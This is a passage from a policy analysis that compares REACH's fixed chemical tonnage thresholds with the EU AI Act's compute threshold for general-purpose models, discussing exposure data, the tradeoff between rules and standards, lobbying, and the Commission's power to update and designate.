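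Eurostat's *Chemicals production and consumption statistics* (2023) puts consumption in 2021 at about 299 million tonnes, so most of the decline came in the next three years. Consumption fell by 14% in 2023 alone, according to EU Reporter's *Production and consumption of chemicals dropped in 2023* (2025). Cefic's *Chemicals versus peers* (2025) puts the industry's latest output index 21% below its 2021 level, and Cefic's *Chemical Trends Report Q1 2026* (2026) gives a further fall of 3.2% year on year. But even if consumption kept falling at the 2021 to 2024 pace of about 8% a year, a tenfold drop would take 27 years. Eurostat revises its series, so comparisons between editions are approximate, and the European Environment Agency advises caution about trends because the data cover only selected chemicals.

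Total chemical volume corresponds to how much compute developers use. Algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability they get from each operation, corresponds more closely to how hazardous an average tonne is, which has hardly changed. Chemicals hazardous to health made up about 78% of EU production in 2004 and 77% in 2024. Those hazardous to the environment stayed between 27% and 31% from 2004 to 2021 and made up 29% in 2024, based on the 66 million tonnes reported in The Brussels Times' *EU chemical production, consumption down over past decade*. Production of chemicals with severe chronic environmental hazards did rise, by 19% between 2004 and 2021, or about 1% a year. These figures cannot include hazards that nobody has identified yet.

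| Quantity | Yearly change | Time to change tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a fixed capability, slower estimate | Divided by 3 | 2.1 years |
| Compute for a fixed capability, faster estimate | Divided by 6 | 1.3 years |
| Compute of the largest training runs | Multiplied by 5 | 1.4 years |
| EU chemical production, 2014 to 2024 | Down 1.6% | 142 years |
| EU chemical consumption, 2014 to 2024 | Down 2.0% | 116 years |
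| EU production of chemicals with severe chronic environmental hazards, 2004 to 2021 | Up 1.0% | 225 years |

The volume of a single substance can grow much faster than this. A successful product may go from 1 tonne to 100 in a few years. Its maker then crosses two of REACH's limits and must submit more data, so the requirements increase without anyone having to amend the bands. By contrast, a better algorithm makes a model more capable without adding to its FLOP count.

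### How well does volume predict exposure?

Eurostat warns that production and consumption are "not synonymous with exposure", because some chemicals stay in closed systems. Regulators rely on volume largely because they have little other exposure data. According to *The Systematic Empirical Evaluation of Models (SEEM) framework*, a presentation by a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) researcher (Wambaugh, 2019), most chemicals have no public exposure data beyond production volume.

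In 2014 Wambaugh and colleagues tested how well a few simple facts about a chemical predict how much of it people take in. The abstract appears in *Scientists rank thousands of substances according to potential exposure level* (2014), an American Chemical Society news report. The researchers estimated the likely daily intake of 106 substances from chemicals and breakdown products in urine samples, which came from a national health survey designed to represent the US population. In a linear regression, the five facts that best predicted intake together explained about 50% of the variation between substances. The same five worked for men and women and for different age groups. The researchers used them to estimate exposure to 7,968 chemicals, most of which had no other numerical estimate.

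Production volume was one of the five factors, as Wambaugh (2014) explains in *Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project*. The other four described how a substance was used: in both consumer products and industrial processes, in industrial processes only, as an active ingredient in pesticides, or as another pesticide ingredient. Volume alone cannot have explained more than the 50% that all five explained together, and probably explained much less. Most of the chemicals the survey detected in people were not high-volume products.

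The study is an imperfect test of REACH's bands. Its volume data covered only sites that made at least 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of a substance a year, so it could not distinguish one tonne from ten. Also, 76 of the 106 substances were active ingredients in pesticides, which the EU regulates mainly under other laws.

*High-Throughput Models for Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization in the ExpoCast Project* (Wambaugh, Setzer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study, also found that use matters a great deal. It compared predictions from existing pollution models with the same survey. Information on use was the best predictor, and the chemicals found in people generally had consumer or indoor uses. This first attempt explained only about 14% of the variation. Wambaugh later acknowledged that it was an unfair test of the pollution models, because it included chemicals that people mostly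 encounter at home as well as those that reach them through the environment.

Volume is a better guide to changes in exposure to one substance than to differences between substances. Arnot, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Prioritizing Chemicals and Data Requirements for Screening-Level Exposure and Risk Assessment*, modelled 12,619 organic chemicals and assumed that one kilogram of each entered the environment every hour. The share that people would take in through air, water and food differed by a factor of about ten million, while REACH's lowest and highest limits differ by a factor of only a thousand. For any one chemical, though, doubling emissions in the model doubled people's intake. An increase from 8 to 80 tonnes is therefore a good sign that exposure to a substance has risen, provided that its uses and the share that escapes into the environment stay the same.

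This work shows that tonnage is a crude proxy, but it gives no reason to think that it has become cruder since 2006. A power to update the limits would do little to make it less crude, because moving the limit from one tonne to two, or to half a tonne, would not change how substances rank. Considering how companies use a substance would probably improve the selection more.

### How a tonne can lose its meaning

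Cheaper testing is the clearest reason to revisit the limits. The EU set them partly by weighing the value of data against the cost of tests. In 2001 the Commission estimated that the base set of tests would cost €85,000, or €8,500 per tonne for a company making ten tonnes a year. If new methods provided equally useful data for €8,500, a company making one tonne a year would pay the same amount per tonne. The original reasoning would then support a limit ten times lower, even if the substance and its uses had not changed.

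Part of this has already happened. Laboratories can use automated tests on cells to find the concentration at which a chemical disturbs a biological process, convert that concentration into a daily dose, and compare the dose with predicted exposure. *Estimating provisional margins of exposure for data-poor chemicals using high-throughput computational methods* applies a computer-based version of this method to more than 45,000 commercial chemicals. Its exposure estimates come from a later version of the EPA model, which still uses production volume as a predictor. *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories* uses cell tests to set priorities for Canada's list of commercial substances, but many chemicals have no known exposure levels.

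These methods work well for deciding what to study next, but much less well as a replacement for a full set of safety data. The fixed limits are an obstacle mainly below one tonne, because the Commission can use the annexes to add cheap tests above that level.

A tonne also has more effect if products become more potent. Suppose a company sells 1.5 tonnes a year of an additive and improves it so that customers need 5% less each year for the same effect. After ten years it sells about 0.9 tonnes and no longer reaches the registration threshold, although the additive may be just as active in use. Cefic reports that production of polymers and some basic organic chemicals fell especially sharply in early 2026, which could shift the mix towards specialised products. But one quarter is too short to show a trend, and the nearly constant hazard shares suggest that any such shift has been slow.

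Combined exposure is harder to measure. Wambaugh cites a study that found at least 3,221 chemical signatures in pooled samples of human blood, many apparently from outside the body. A small amount of one substance can matter more when people are exposed to others at the same time. The American Chemical Society's report puts the US inventory at about 80,000 chemicals, growing by 700 to 1,000 a year, or roughly 1%, although many older entries may no longer be in use. According to *Cumulative Risk Assessment Toolbox*, assessors usually estimate combined exposure by adding up predictions for individual chemicals. Missing data on one substance therefore weaken the assessment of the whole mixture. A lower threshold would fill some of these gaps, but it would not require anyone to assess the substances together.

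### What companies gain from a fixed number

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive safely. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law's details are decided. Legislators decide them in advance for a rule, while a court or regulator decides them for a standard after people have acted. A rule takes more effort to write but less to follow and apply, so it is worth writing when many people face the same question. But it will cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

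On this account, a rule suits REACH because thousands of companies need to know whether they must register. If the studies and consultations behind a threshold cost €1 million, that would be about €43 for each of the 23,000 or so substances registered by September 2020, but €33,000 for each of the roughly 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. The Commission would also have to pay again for every update. Even so, €33,000 is small compared with the estimated $7 million cost of performing 10^25 FLOP, so the cost of analysis is a weak reason for leaving the AI threshold unchanged.

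Predictability matters more in chemicals because companies need longer to comply. A new dossier can take five years, during which a proxy that changes by 2% a year moves by only about 10%. If AI training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 30% during a four-month training run. Keeping a threshold fixed for the years a chemical company needs therefore loses less accuracy than keeping one fixed for the months an AI developer needs.

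A fixed limit also protects companies that have already paid for tests. If a company making 12 tonnes of a chemical bought the tests required from 10 tonnes, and the EU then raised the limit to 20, a rival that started making 12 tonnes the following year would not have to buy them. Lowering the limit would treat the two companies more equally, since both would need the same data, but it would add new costs for products launched under the old limit.

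In AI law, equal treatment is partly an argument against keeping the threshold fixed, because a fixed threshold treats equal amounts of compute equally, but not equally capable models. GPT-4 is above the threshold, while the much newer and more capable DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is below it.

### The costs of adjustability

If officials can change a threshold, companies have a reason to lobby them. The AI Act's threshold affects few developers, each with a lot at stake, and they know their compliance costs much better than the Commission does. France and Germany have already pressed for a higher threshold on their companies' behalf. Fixed limits make it harder for either side to win a change, though they do not end lobbying, as the long dispute over revising REACH showed.

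Uncertainty during development is a limited problem. The objection period for a delegated act normally lasts about as long as a training run, so a developer would often finish training before a new threshold applied. A higher threshold could only benefit the developer, while a lower one might suddenly impose heavier duties on a finished model, though a transition period could soften this.

The Commission may also not use its power to change the threshold, which leaves companies with some of the disadvantages of both systems. They must comply with a threshold from 2023, but they cannot treat it as settled while governments and experts are asking the Commission to replace it.

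### Is a power to update enough?

Uuk argues that the AI Act's legislators deliberately left details to instruments that are easier to change than the law itself. His main example is the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Nearly a thousand participants helped to draft the code, which came out in July 2025. It is good evidence that the EU can fill in technical detail outside the legislative process. But the Act instructed the AI Office to organise the code, and the new duties would have been awkward to apply without one. If the Commission does nothing about the compute threshold, by contrast, the old number continues to apply.

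The Commission has repeatedly used its power to amend the REACH annexes, but many of those changes had a fairly clear technical purpose. Before changing the compute threshold, it has to choose which models the threshold should cover, and a simple procedure does not help much with that choice.

Deadlines can help. The law that amended the AI Act in July 2026 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on certain high-risk AI systems in products by 2 August 2027, as Mondaq reports, but the legislators set no such deadline for the compute threshold. Under REACH, reviews with deadlines had mixed results. A deadline to review a number is weaker than a deadline to decide on one, because the Commission can complete a review without changing the number or explaining why it is still right.

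The two records therefore suggest that a power to update a threshold is not enough. The power may still be useful, because the Commission could still use it, and much faster than the EU could amend REACH's articles.

### How far designation and rebuttal help

Erben and colleagues reply that a compute threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can also designate models individually. In Kaplow's terms, designation and rebuttal add a standard that corrects some of the rule's mistakes. The most compute-intensive models also remain above 10^25 FLOP as training runs grow, so an unchanged threshold still covers many of the most important models.

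This reply is convincing while the mistakes are few. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If 10^26 is now the better threshold, the presumption will wrongly apply to all of them. If all their providers contested it within a year, the AI Office would receive about one case a week. Designation also becomes harder as algorithms improve, because the Commission has to watch more models below the threshold.

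Under REACH, authorities cannot require registration of a substance made in quantities below one tonne a year. They can restrict the substance, but a company making 0.8 tonnes a year of something very potent does not have to register it, however strong the case for a dossier. The AI Act handles such exceptions better because it allows models below the compute threshold to be designated individually. It needs this power because its threshold produces new exceptions every few months.
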